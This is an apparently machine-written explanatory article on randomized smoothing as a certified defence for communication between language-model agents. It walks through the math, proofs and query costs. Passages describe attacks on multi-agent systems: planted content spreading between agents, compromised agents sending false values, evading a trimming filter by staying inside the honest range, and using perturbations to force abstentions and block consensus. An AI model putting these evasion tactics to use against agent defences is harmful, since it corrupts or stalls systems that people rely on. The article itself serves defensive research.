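# Randomized smoothing as a certified defence for communication between AI agents: the certified radius and the noise level

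## What is at risk when agents exchange messages, and what does a certificate promise?

Randomized smoothing is a method for protecting a decision-making program against small errors in its input, whether accidental or deliberate. The user makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the program on every copy, and combines the answers by vote or by average. The combined answer is usually steadier than any single one. For a vote, the user can also calculate a distance, called the certified radius, such that no smaller change to the input can alter the result. Researchers developed the method in 2018 and 2019 for image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to a category. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied it to groups of agents that run on large language models, the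 text-generating systems behind chatbots. An agent here is a program that receives messages from other agents and uses them to make a decision or update a value it holds.

### Ten agents in a ring

Hu and colleagues simulate ten agents arranged in a ring. Each agent's state is a number between 0 and 1, which could represent a drone's position along a line, an opinion or a proposed solution. In every round, each agent receives a report from each of its two neighbours, and its language model picks a new state based on the two reported numbers and its own. The aim is consensus, where all ten agents end up with the same number.

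The set-up goes back to *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), in which Chen, Ji and colleagues gave agents numbers between 0 and 100 and asked them to agree, without telling them how. The agents, which ran on GPT-3.5 (now an old model), usually moved to the average of the values they saw, and the group settled close to the average of the starting values.

Suppose agent 4 holds 0.50 and its neighbours, agents 3 and 5, hold 0.44 and 0.56. If agent 4 averages the three values, it stays at 0.50. If agent 3's report instead arrives as 0.74, the average becomes 0.60. In the next round agent 4, although it is working correctly, passes this 0.60 on to both neighbours, and each ends up about 0.03 higher than it should be. If all ten agents keep averaging and nothing else goes wrong, the error spreads around the ring and the final shared value is off by only 0.01. A repeated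 false report does much more damage, because under pure averaging a single agent that always reports the same number will eventually bring the other nine to that number. Chen and colleagues saw something close to this when they instructed some agents to be stubborn, and those agents largely determined where the group ended up.

Language models do not always average so reliably, and groups of them can fail even when no message is false. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a similar game in which every agent received messages from every other, using two small models from the Qwen3 family. Without any attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement (67.4% for the larger model, 15.8% for the smaller). The test was strict because the agents had to settle on a number that one of them had started with, and a plain average would normally fail it. Attackers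 lowered the success rate further, mostly by keeping the group from agreeing before time ran out and seldom by bringing it to a corrupted value. A defence for the ring therefore has to address both wrong consensus and no consensus, and false messages cause only part of either.

### How a report goes wrong

The 0.74 that reaches agent 4 could have more than one cause. Someone with access to the channel may have intercepted and rewritten the message, with both agents working correctly. Or an attacker may control agent 3, which then sends 0.74 while its state is 0.44. There may also be no attacker, and the language model behind agent 3 made the number up. This is a hallucination, which Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, define as plausible but factually incorrect content without support from verifiable evidence. Chen and colleagues observed one in their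 own runs. An agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81 and moved towards 81 itself, and the others followed.

Agent 4 cannot tell the three cases apart, so Hu and colleagues treat them all as one quantity, the difference between the input the agent should have received and the input it did receive. That keeps the mathematics simple, but it hides a difference in how large the errors can be. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has a reason to keep each alteration small, and Hu and colleagues assume a cap on its size, but nothing keeps an invented number close to the true one.

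*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the mechanism people fear, in which one agent's unsupported claim enters its neighbours' contexts (the text they work from), and they take it as evidence and repeat it, making it look more credible each time. Jamshidi and colleagues found less alarming results when they passed answers along 500 chains of agents and scored the share of unsupported content from 0 to 1. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. This is only mildly reassuring for the ring, because those agents could see the original question and draw on what they knew about the subject, whereas agent 4 can check 0.74 only against two other numbers.

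Deliberate attacks on such systems have grown more varied than the ring suggests. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, sorts attackers by where they start: outside the system, planting content that the agents will read; at the user's interface; inside the system, controlling one or more agents; or in the shared infrastructure, such as the component that routes messages. Planted content can spread from agent to agent and stay in shared memory long after the original source has gone. The pattern of connections between agents determines how many steps an attack needs to reach a given agent. The survey also finds that a set of individually truthful reports can lead a group to a false belief. This is a problem for any defence that looks for altered messages, because no message has been altered.

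### Measuring the error

Agent 4's true input is (0.50, 0.44, 0.56), but it received (0.50, 0.74, 0.56). The difference, (0, 0.30, 0), is the perturbation δ. Its size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is 0.30. If one neighbour's report were off by 0.30 and the other's by 0.40, the size would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.50, less than their sum of 0.70. Because all reports lie between 0 and 1, two lying neighbours can produce a perturbation of size at most √2, or about 1.41.

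The noise in randomized smoothing is different from the perturbation, which has already happened by the time the input arrives. The defender then deliberately adds noise to every copy of the input, with an independent draw for each number in the list. This noise is Gaussian, meaning that each amount is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets its width and is called the noise level here. About 68% of draws fall within one σ of zero and about 95% within two. With σ = 0.1, a report of 0.56 becomes a value between 0.46 and 0.66 roughly two times out of three.

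One more piece of notation comes with the bell curve. The function Φ gives the share of the curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations:

- Φ(0) = 0.50
- Φ(1) ≈ 0.84
- Φ(2) ≈ 0.98

Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the inverse function, Φ⁻¹, gives about 1 for 0.84. Randomized smoothing needs the inverse to turn the share of noisy copies that led to the same answer into a distance.

A certificate also needs a definition of "the same answer". This is trivial for an image classifier, whose answer is a category. An agent's answer is a number, and almost any change in the input will shift it a little. Hu and colleagues therefore divide the possible answers into decision regions and count all answers in one region as the same decision. If the values between 0.4 and 0.6 form one region, a move from 0.50 to 0.58 counts as no change, while a move from 0.59 to 0.61 counts as a different decision.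 The false report of 0.74 would move agent 4's answer exactly to the edge of the region. The designer chooses where to draw these borders, and any guarantee is only as meaningful as the regions are.

In the voting version of the method, the unprotected agent is the base function f. The smoothed function g sends f many noisy copies of the input and returns the region in which most of the answers fall. The certified radius r grows with the noise level and with the winning region's lead over the runner-up.

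### Tested defences and proven ones

Interest in proofs grew out of the failures of image classifiers. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Pictures changed in this way are called adversarial examples. The standard illustration is a small sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. Researchers soon designed defences and showed that they stopped the attacks known at the time. Defences supported by this kind of test are called empirical. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) says that usually the most one can claim for such a defence is that a specific attack failed to find a harmful change.

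That has proved to be weak evidence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on an effect that attackers can get around. Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they adapted attacks to each of 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had first been published with attack success rates near zero.

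An experiment very close to the ring shows how a defence can look better than it is. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest language-model agents agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while a growing number of attackers tried to split them. Before each update, a filter removed the highest and lowest proposals, as many at each end as there were attackers. Classical theory guarantees that agreement is achievable only while attackers make up less than a third of the group, which with 15 honest agents means at most seven. The filter kept working almost perfectly with more attackers than that. Anand and Pappas attribute this to their attackers always pushing towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and note that an attacker who stayed inside the honest range could evade it. Above seven attackers, where the theoretical guarantee no longer applies,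 the experiment therefore shows only that the filter works well against one rather crude strategy.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. The proof covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it depends only on the size of the change to the input, not on how the attacker found it. With randomized smoothing, however, nobody can compute exactly how often f would answer in each region, so the defender estimates this from samples and accepts a small chance, the failure probability α, that the resulting radius is too large.

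The method grew out of differential privacy, which adds randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record can shift the distribution of results only slightly. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that if one treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records, the same mathematics limits what an attacker can achieve by changing pixels. They produced the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, then proved a larger radius using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both results still understated the protection. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from the same information,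 and gave the method its present name. Their best ImageNet classifier for perturbations of size up to 0.5 was provably right on 49% of test images, compared with 67% when the images were unaltered. (A size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255.) Their theorem assumes nothing about the inner workings of f, which makes it attractive for language models that users can reach only through questions and answers. Hu and colleagues adopted the method in an August 2025 paper in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, intended for groups of drones.

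### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate concerns whether a decision changes, not whether it was good in the first place. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that users tend to confuse the two. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same answer with the same confidence. It gets a certificate for every input but is useless. In the ring, an agent that always answered 0.50 would have an unlimited certified radius.

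An attacked input can also receive a certificate. Agent 4 never sees its true input, so it can only calculate a radius around the input it received. Suppose that radius is 0.15. If agent 3's true value of 0.44 arrived as 0.54, the perturbation is 0.10, so the true input lies within the radius and the smoothed decision is the same as it would have been without the attack. If it arrived as 0.74, the true input is 0.30 away, so the guarantee no longer applies and the decision may have changed. Agent 4 calculates the same radius in both cases, so it cannot tell from the certificate which case it is in. To use the certificate, the designer needs an independent reason to believe that errors stay below 0.15, such as the known accuracy of a sensor.

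Cullen and colleagues say that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". That seems too harsh where such an independent bound exists, but about right where a user reads the certificate as proof that no attack has taken place. They also note that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so they recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

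The kind of change matters as much as its size. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person, but many of its pixels have changed, so a certificate based on Euclidean length is unlikely to cover the rotation. A similar problem arises in the ring. If agent 3's report never arrives, agent 4 has two numbers instead of three, and there is no perturbation whose size can be compared with r.

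## Why does adding random noise give a guaranteed radius?

A single answer from an agent can change abruptly when its input changes slightly. Suppose agent 4 has to decide whether the group's average has passed 0.6. Averages of 0.599 and 0.601 lead to opposite answers, and with a language model nobody can list all the points at which the answer jumps.

The share of noisy copies that lead to a given answer is much steadier than the base function f's answer on a single input. When the input moves a little, the old and new clouds of noisy copies overlap almost completely. f therefore receives nearly the same mix of inputs, and its mix of answers can change only slightly. The certified radius is calculated from the exact limit on that change.

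### The theorem

At an input x, the smoothed function g of Cohen and colleagues returns the answer that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x. Call the probability of that answer p_A and the probability of the runner-up p_B. The theorem is that g gives the same answer at every input whose distance from x is less than

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

A defender who knows only p_A can assume the worst, which is that all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up, so that p_B = 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) equals −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula shortens to

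r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.1, a top probability of 0.6 gives a radius of about 0.025, 0.9 gives 0.128, 0.99 gives 0.233 and 0.999 gives 0.309. Each tenfold cut in the share of other answers adds less to the radius. Going from 10% to 1% adds 0.105, and going from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.076. The radius becomes infinite only if f gives the same answer practically everywhere. The false report of 0.74 in the ring was 0.30 away from the truth, which is just inside the radius for 0.999 and outside the other three.

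The defender can only estimate p_A and p_B from samples, but the theorem still holds with a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B in their place.

### The proof for two answers

Suppose agent 4 has two possible answers, A for "at or below 0.6" and B for "above 0.6". We know nothing about f except that it answers A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud that is densest at x and thins out equally in all directions. Changing the input to x + δ moves the cloud's centre to x + δ but leaves its shape and the function f unchanged. A still wins the vote if f returns A on more than half of the shifted cloud. The proof has to establish this using only the share of the original cloud on which f returns A.

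Many different functions answer A on, say, 90% of the original cloud. The proof looks for the one that gives A the smallest share of the shifted cloud, because if A wins even there, it wins for all of them. Every point z has a density in each cloud, and the density in the shifted cloud divided by the density in the original is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²)),

where |δ| is the size of the perturbation. The product δ·(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, so nothing else about z matters. Points far back, opposite to the direction of the shift, are relatively rare in the shifted cloud, and points far forward are relatively common.

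The worst function therefore assigns A to the points with the lowest ratio first and continues until A covers 90% of the original cloud. Any other choice swaps some of these points for ones with a higher ratio, which gives A a larger share of the shifted cloud. The worst function answers A everywhere behind a flat border at right angles to δ, and B everywhere in front of it. Each side of the border is called a half-space.

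This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best way to decide which of two distributions produced an observation, given a fixed limit on false alarms, is to compare the same kind of ratio with a threshold. The worst f for the defender is therefore the best detector of the shift. If the shift is too small for that detector to overturn the vote, no other function can overturn it.

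What remains is to find the border. Measured along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation σ. For A to cover a share p_A of the original cloud, the border must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in front of x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards the border by |δ|, which leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|. Dividing by σ gives this distance in standard deviations, so the share of the shifted cloud that still lies behind the border is

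Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ).

No function with the same p_A can give A a smaller share of the vote than this. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.05 leaves A with at least 78% of the vote, and one of size 0.10 leaves it with at least 61%. At 0.15 the guaranteed share is 41%, so A may lose.

The vote is safe as long as the share exceeds one half. Since Φ(0) = 0.5, the number inside the outer brackets must be positive, which means |δ| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The right-hand side is the short formula for the radius.

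The formula for the radius does not include the number of coordinates, because only the part of the noise that lies along δ matters. This explains why the method can work on images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a total length of about 97. Cohen and colleagues used this noise level to certify perturbations of size 0.5, and they describe the noise as drowning out the perturbation. But in the ring, Agent 4's input has only three numbers, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of about 0.17, roughly the size of the errors it is supposed to protect against.

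### A limit on how fast probabilities change

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a shorter derivation of the same radius. They apply Φ⁻¹ to the probability that f gives a given answer under noise, and show that the result changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. They prove this for σ = 1, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) states it for any noise level. The most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input is called its Lipschitz constant, so this function is 1/σ-Lipschitz.

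With σ = 0.1 the limit is 10 per unit. An answer with probability 0.99 starts at Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. A perturbation of size 0.1 can lower this by at most 1, to 1.33, which is a probability of about 0.91. The shifted-probability formula gives the same figure.

The full theorem follows easily from this form. The leading answer starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the runner-up at Φ⁻¹(p_B). A perturbation can lower the leader by at most |δ|/σ and raise the runner-up by at most the same amount. If both move by the maximum, they meet when each has covered half the gap, which gives the formula its factor of one half. Hu and colleagues use the same two limits in their proof for agents. For each decision region, they treat f as a yes-or-no function that indicates whether the agent's answer falls in that region, so the proof works even though the answer itself is a number.

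With more than two regions, knowing p_B can give a larger certified radius. Suppose that 60% of the noisy copies lead to one region and the other 40% spread evenly over four more. The runner-up has a probability of only 0.1, and the radius at σ = 0.1 is 0.077, about three times the 0.025 that follows from p_A alone. The radius can be positive even when the most likely region has a probability below one half. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.30, it is 0.020 at the same σ, while the formula that uses only p_A gives no guarantee.

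Salman and colleagues also derive a limit for the plain probability, which at σ = 1 can change by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit. At σ = 0.1, the radius that follows from this limit can never exceed 0.063, however large the majority. Applying Φ⁻¹ removes this cap because it takes into account that a probability close to 1 falls more slowly than one close to one half.

The limit holds for the smoothed version of any function with values between 0 and 1, so researchers have also applied it to things other than votes. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), for example, applies it to a robustness score for encoders, the parts of a model that turn an input into a list of numerical features.

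### Why p_A and p_B allow no larger radius

The half-space in the proof is itself a possible f. It produces exactly the probabilities that the defender observed, and its vote changes as soon as the perturbation exceeds r. Such a function exists for every direction of δ. Cohen and colleagues conclude that someone who knows only p_A and p_B cannot certify any perturbation larger than r. (They assume that the two values add up to at most 1, which does not disadvantage the defender.) In the literature, such a certificate is called tight. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) defines a tight certificate as the best one obtainable from black-box knowledge of the prediction probability alone.

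For some agents, the certified radius equals the size of the smallest perturbation that can change the decision. Suppose agent 4 averages its three numbers and checks whether the result exceeds 0.6. Its true input, (0.50, 0.44, 0.56), has an average of 0.50. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each number becomes noise with a standard deviation of 0.058 on the average, so the threshold of 0.6 is 1.73 standard deviations away. That gives p_A = 0.958 and a radius of 0.173. The smallest perturbation that raises the average by 0.1 adds 0.1 to each of the three numbers, and its size is √0.03, which is also 0.173.

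Cohen and colleagues prove that the match is exact for every function that uses a weighted sum to decide between two answers. The match is exact at any noise level. For example, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers p_A to 0.807 but leaves the radius at 0.173.

The example also shows that a certified radius doesn't account for which inputs an attacker can change. The smallest harmful perturbation changes agent 4's own state, which an attacker who tampers with the messages may not be able to alter. If only the two neighbours' reports can change, both have to rise by 0.15, a perturbation of size 0.21. If only agent 3's report can change, it has to rise by 0.30. The radius applies equally in all directions, so it can't exceed the size of the smallest harmful perturbation.

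If the decision region is the one from the ring, between 0.4 and 0.6, with another region on either side, the formulas no longer match the true radius exactly. The averaging agent has p_A = 0.917, and the regions above and below each have probability 0.042. The full formula gives a radius of 0.156 and the short one gives 0.138, but the vote actually holds up to 0.173.

The gap can be much wider. Cohen and colleagues construct a function whose vote never changes but whose certified radius is arbitrarily small. In the ring's units, an example would be an agent with a single input, 0.50, that answers B for values between 0.44 and 0.56 and A for all others. With σ = 0.1, about 55% of the noisy copies fall outside this band, so A wins narrowly and the certified radius is only 0.012. Yet moving the input in either direction puts fewer copies inside the band, so A's lead grows. The two probabilities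 at 0.50 are the same as for a half-space whose border is 0.012 away, so the defender cannot tell from them which of the two functions f is.

A larger certificate for the same g therefore requires more information about f. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the certificate of Cohen and colleagues as based on information from a single noise distribution, the one used for smoothing. A defender could also query f under other kinds of noise. In the band example, a few queries with narrower noise would show that B occupies only a small region.

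### How the bounds of 2018 fell short

The two earlier certificates use the same p_A, p_B and σ but give smaller radii because they describe the overlap of the two clouds less precisely.

Lecuyer and colleagues used the standard guarantee of differential privacy, which has two parameters, here called β and γ. For any set of answers, the probability under one cloud is at most e^β times the probability under the other, plus γ. Applying this once to the leader and once to the runner-up shows that the leader stays ahead if

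p_A > e^(2β) × p_B + (1 + e^β) × γ.

For Gaussian noise, the usual rule connecting these parameters to the size of the perturbation is |δ| = σβ/√(2 log(1.25/γ)). Because this rule applies only when β is at most 1, the certified radius cannot exceed about 0.57σ, even if f gives the same answer to every noisy copy.

Li and colleagues replaced the two parameters with the Rényi divergence, which comes in a range of orders. For two Gaussian clouds, the divergence of order a is a|δ|²/(2σ²). Passing both clouds through f cannot increase it. They then calculated how large the divergence between two sets of answer probabilities must be before the most likely answer can differ. If p_B = 1 − p_A, this leads to

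r = σ × √(−(2/a) × log(2M)), with M = (½p_A^(1−a) + ½p_B^(1−a))^(1/(1−a)),

where the defender picks the order a > 1 that makes r largest. There is no ceiling this time, but each order still condenses the relationship between the clouds into one number, and some detail gets lost.

The radii for σ = 0.1 and p_B = 1 − p_A compare as follows:

| p_A | Differential privacy (2018) | Rényi divergence (2018) | Neyman-Pearson (2019) |
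|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.055 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| 0.999 | 0.057 | 0.258 | 0.309 |

Differential privacy can also give exactly the same radius as Cohen and colleagues obtained. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), which Lecuyer co-wrote, derives it from a newer definition of privacy. This definition replaces the two parameters with a curve that records how well the best test could tell two inputs apart at each false-alarm rate. The loss in 2018 came from summarising this curve with β and γ.

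The privacy approach also covers programs that see several noisy versions of one input. Lyu and colleagues prove that versions with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on count as a single version with noise level 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …). For example, two versions at 0.1 count as one at about 0.071.

### What the theorem asks of the agent

The proof uses only the probabilities of f's answers, so f can be a black box. Other certification methods need more than these probabilities. One is to build a network with a known, small Lipschitz constant, which gives a radius from a single run, without sampling. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult for language models. Their attention layer, which relates the words of a text to one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know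 of no transformer (the type of network used in today's language models) with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks. Smoothing avoids the problem because the smoothed function has a known Lipschitz bound even when f has none. However, it requires many queries, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

A better base classifier f still helps, because it raises p_A. Salman and colleagues kept the same theorem but trained f on attacks against its smoothed version. On ImageNet, this raised the share of test images provably classified correctly under perturbations of size up to 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Someone who rents a language model usually cannot retrain it this way.

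The theorem also allows f to be random, which is essential for language models because they may answer the same message differently each time. In the proof, each point then has some chance of leading to A and some chance of leading to B, instead of belonging wholly to one. The worst case is still the half-space, because moving some of A's share to points with a higher ratio can only raise A's probability under the shifted noise.

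The guarantee requires the chance of each answer to depend only on the noisy copy that f has just received, which matters for agents with a memory. If an agent receives 100 copies at σ = 0.1 in one continuing conversation, it can average them, and by the rule of Lyu and colleagues they are equivalent to a single copy with a noise level of 0.01. For the same p_A, the true certified radius is then a tenth of the radius the formula gives for σ = 0.1. Each query should therefore start a fresh conversation.

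The guarantee applies to g, not to f. An agent might answer A on 99% of the noisy copies of a message but B on the exact message, for instance because the language model reacts oddly to a round number such as 0.50. At σ = 0.1 the smoothed decision is then A, with a certified radius of 0.233, but a single query with the exact message returns B. If a designer calculates the radius but lets the agent act on one ordinary answer, the guarantee doesn't cover that answer. Nor does it cover the average of the answers, which is a different smoothed function from the vote and needs its own guarantee.

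## How are the noise level and the number of queries chosen?

A defender estimates p_A by querying the model, and each query takes time and usually costs money. The number of queries limits the radius the defender can prove to a certain multiple of the noise level σ, so the defender has to choose the number of queries and σ together.

### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues give two procedures, CERTIFY and PREDICT. CERTIFY returns an answer with a radius, while PREDICT returns only an answer and needs far fewer queries.

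CERTIFY first sends f a small batch of noisy copies and takes the most frequent answer as its candidate. It then sends a fresh, larger batch of n copies, counts how many produce the candidate, and uses this count to calculate a lower bound on p_A. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. Hu and colleagues also sample in two stages for their agents.

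Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the lower bound in 1934. If k of the n copies led to the candidate, the bound is the value of p_A at which a count of k or more would have a probability of exactly α. At any lower p_A, such a count would be less likely. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that the bound is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, so software can compute it in one line.

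With α = 0.001 and n = 100, the candidate needs at least 66 votes for CERTIFY to return a radius. With 95 votes, the lower bound on p_A is 0.845 and the radius is 1.01σ. If p_A really were 0.95, the exact radius would be 1.64σ, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by more than a third. With 950 votes out of 1,000, the radius rises to 1.44σ.

The second batch of queries has to be fresh because the most common answer in the first may lead only by chance. Suppose f gives two answers, A and B, with equal probability. Ten queries all return A about once in 1,024 tries, which is within the accepted error probability of 0.001. But they all return the same answer, whether A or B, twice as often. A defender who used the same ten queries to pick the winner and calculate its bound would therefore return a false certificate with a probability of almost 0.002. A poor choice in the first batch does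 little harm, because CERTIFY will almost always abstain after the second if the candidate has less than half of the true vote.

PREDICT uses a single batch and compares the two most frequent answers. It returns the leader only if two equally probable answers would produce a lead that large with probability at most α, and otherwise abstains. At α = 0.001, a vote of 67 to 33 is enough, as are 11 unanimous answers. PREDICT returns an answer other than g's with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 queries, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 queries took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate with 100,000.

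An attacker can exploit these abstentions while staying within the certified radius. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, a perturbation of size 0.10 can lower A's share of the vote to 61%. A still wins, so g's decision doesn't change. But PREDICT needs 67 votes out of 100 to return A, and with a true share of 61%, A gets fewer than that about 87% of the time. In the ring, an agent that abstains has to keep its old state or make more queries, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to prevent consensus.

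Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading answer keeps a comfortable margin. If A has to keep 80% of the vote, PREDICT with 100 queries returns an answer more than 99% of the time, but by the shifted-probability formula, the radius falls from 0.128 to σ × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.8)) = 0.044.

### The most that n queries can prove

The best result a defender can hope for is that all n queries in the second batch lead to the candidate. If its true probability is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). The largest radius that n queries can certify is therefore

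r = σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, nine unanimous answers give a bound of 0.464, which is below one half and so certifies nothing. A tenth matching answer raises the bound to just above one half.

| Unanimous answers (n) | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 20 | 0.708 | 0.55σ |
| 50 | 0.871 | 1.13σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
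| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

The number of queries limits the certified radius for every agent, however stable. Even for an agent that always answers 0.50, 100 queries certify a radius of only 1.5σ. Certifying a radius of σ takes at least 40 queries, 2σ takes 301, 3σ takes 5,114 and 4σ takes about 218,000.

Accepting a larger failure probability α raises the maximum certified radius noticeably when there are few queries. With 100 unanimous answers, the radius is 1.70σ at α = 0.01 and 1.89σ at α = 0.05. With 100,000 queries, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the maximum only from 3.81σ to 3.91σ. But α applies to a single decision, so when a network of agents makes many, the chance of at least one failure can be higher than α.

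Cohen and colleagues used 100 queries to pick the candidate and 100,000 for the bound. This is tolerable for an image classifier that processes hundreds of pictures at a time, although *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify the whole ImageNet test set at over 1,500 GPU-hours. It is impractical for language-model agents. If the ten agents in the ring each certified one decision per round with these settings, every round would take about a million model calls. At one second per call, an agent that made its calls one after another would wait about 28 hours for a decision. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but would not reduce the amount charged for them.

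### Working with fewer queries

A hundred queries can certify a substantial part of the radius that thousands would. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared different numbers of queries on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They paired harmful requests with an image, added noise to the image only, and had a second model judge whether each response was harmful. With 100 queries, the average certified radius was about 60% of that with 1,000 queries and about half of that with 10,000. The ceilings in the table predict nearly the same ratios, 61% and 47%.

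Seferis and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb. If p_A is above 0.7 for most inputs, n queries certify roughly 1 − 1.64z/√n of the radius that unlimited queries would give, where z is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. This comes to 46% for 100 queries, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The rule underestimates the radius for small batches. Below 29 queries it gives a radius of zero, although 20 unanimous answers certify a radius of 0.55σ.

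In the reported timings, up to about 50 queries took 1.6 seconds on four A100 graphics processors, hardly longer than one query, because the hardware processed them together. A batch of 100 took 2.8 seconds, and a batch of 1,000 took 38 seconds. These timings are encouraging for agents, but a customer who rents a model by the call may not see the same benefit, since the provider fills its batches with other customers' queries and charges for each query.

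A defender can save further queries by stopping early, but the usual bound is valid only if n is fixed in advance. If the defender recalculates the bound after every query and stops at the first good result, the probability of error can exceed α. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every step simultaneously with probability 1 − α.

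One method sets up an imaginary betting game for each possible value of p_A. The game is fair if that value is the true one, so a player is unlikely ever to multiply the starting money by 1/α. If the player's money reaches that level (a thousandfold increase for α = 0.001), the defender rules the value out. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the method needed 531 queries on average to decide whether a prediction was certifiable at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At radius 2, it needed 2,130 instead of 4,623. The savings are largest in clear cases, such as when the first few dozen answers are split evenly. The method suits an agent that only needs to know whether it can withstand errors of a stated size.

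Voráček also improves the bound for a fixed n by using a random number w between 0 and 1 in the calculation. With unanimous answers the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n), so half the time 100 queries certify 1.55σ or more instead of 1.50σ. The gain is small, and two defenders with identical votes can report different radii.

Another refinement is to estimate the runner-up's probability, p_B, as well, instead of assigning it all the probability that remains after the top answer. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) directly bounds the gap between the top two answers' probabilities. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images certified at radius 0.5 only slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%.

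Some recent methods nearly eliminate the queries, but they weaken the guarantee or need more access to the model. Lin and colleagues run the network once and calculate approximately how noise in the input would affect the output, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. However, the radius is only as reliable as the approximation, and the method requires the network's internal values, so it can't be used with a rented language model.

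In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that needs fewer queries. They run the full procedure on a few hundred example inputs, then set a threshold for the classifier's score on a single noisy copy so that unstable inputs rarely pass. Choosing the answer takes 50 queries and approving it takes one. On ImageNet, the test approved 56% of images at radius 0.14, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 queries.

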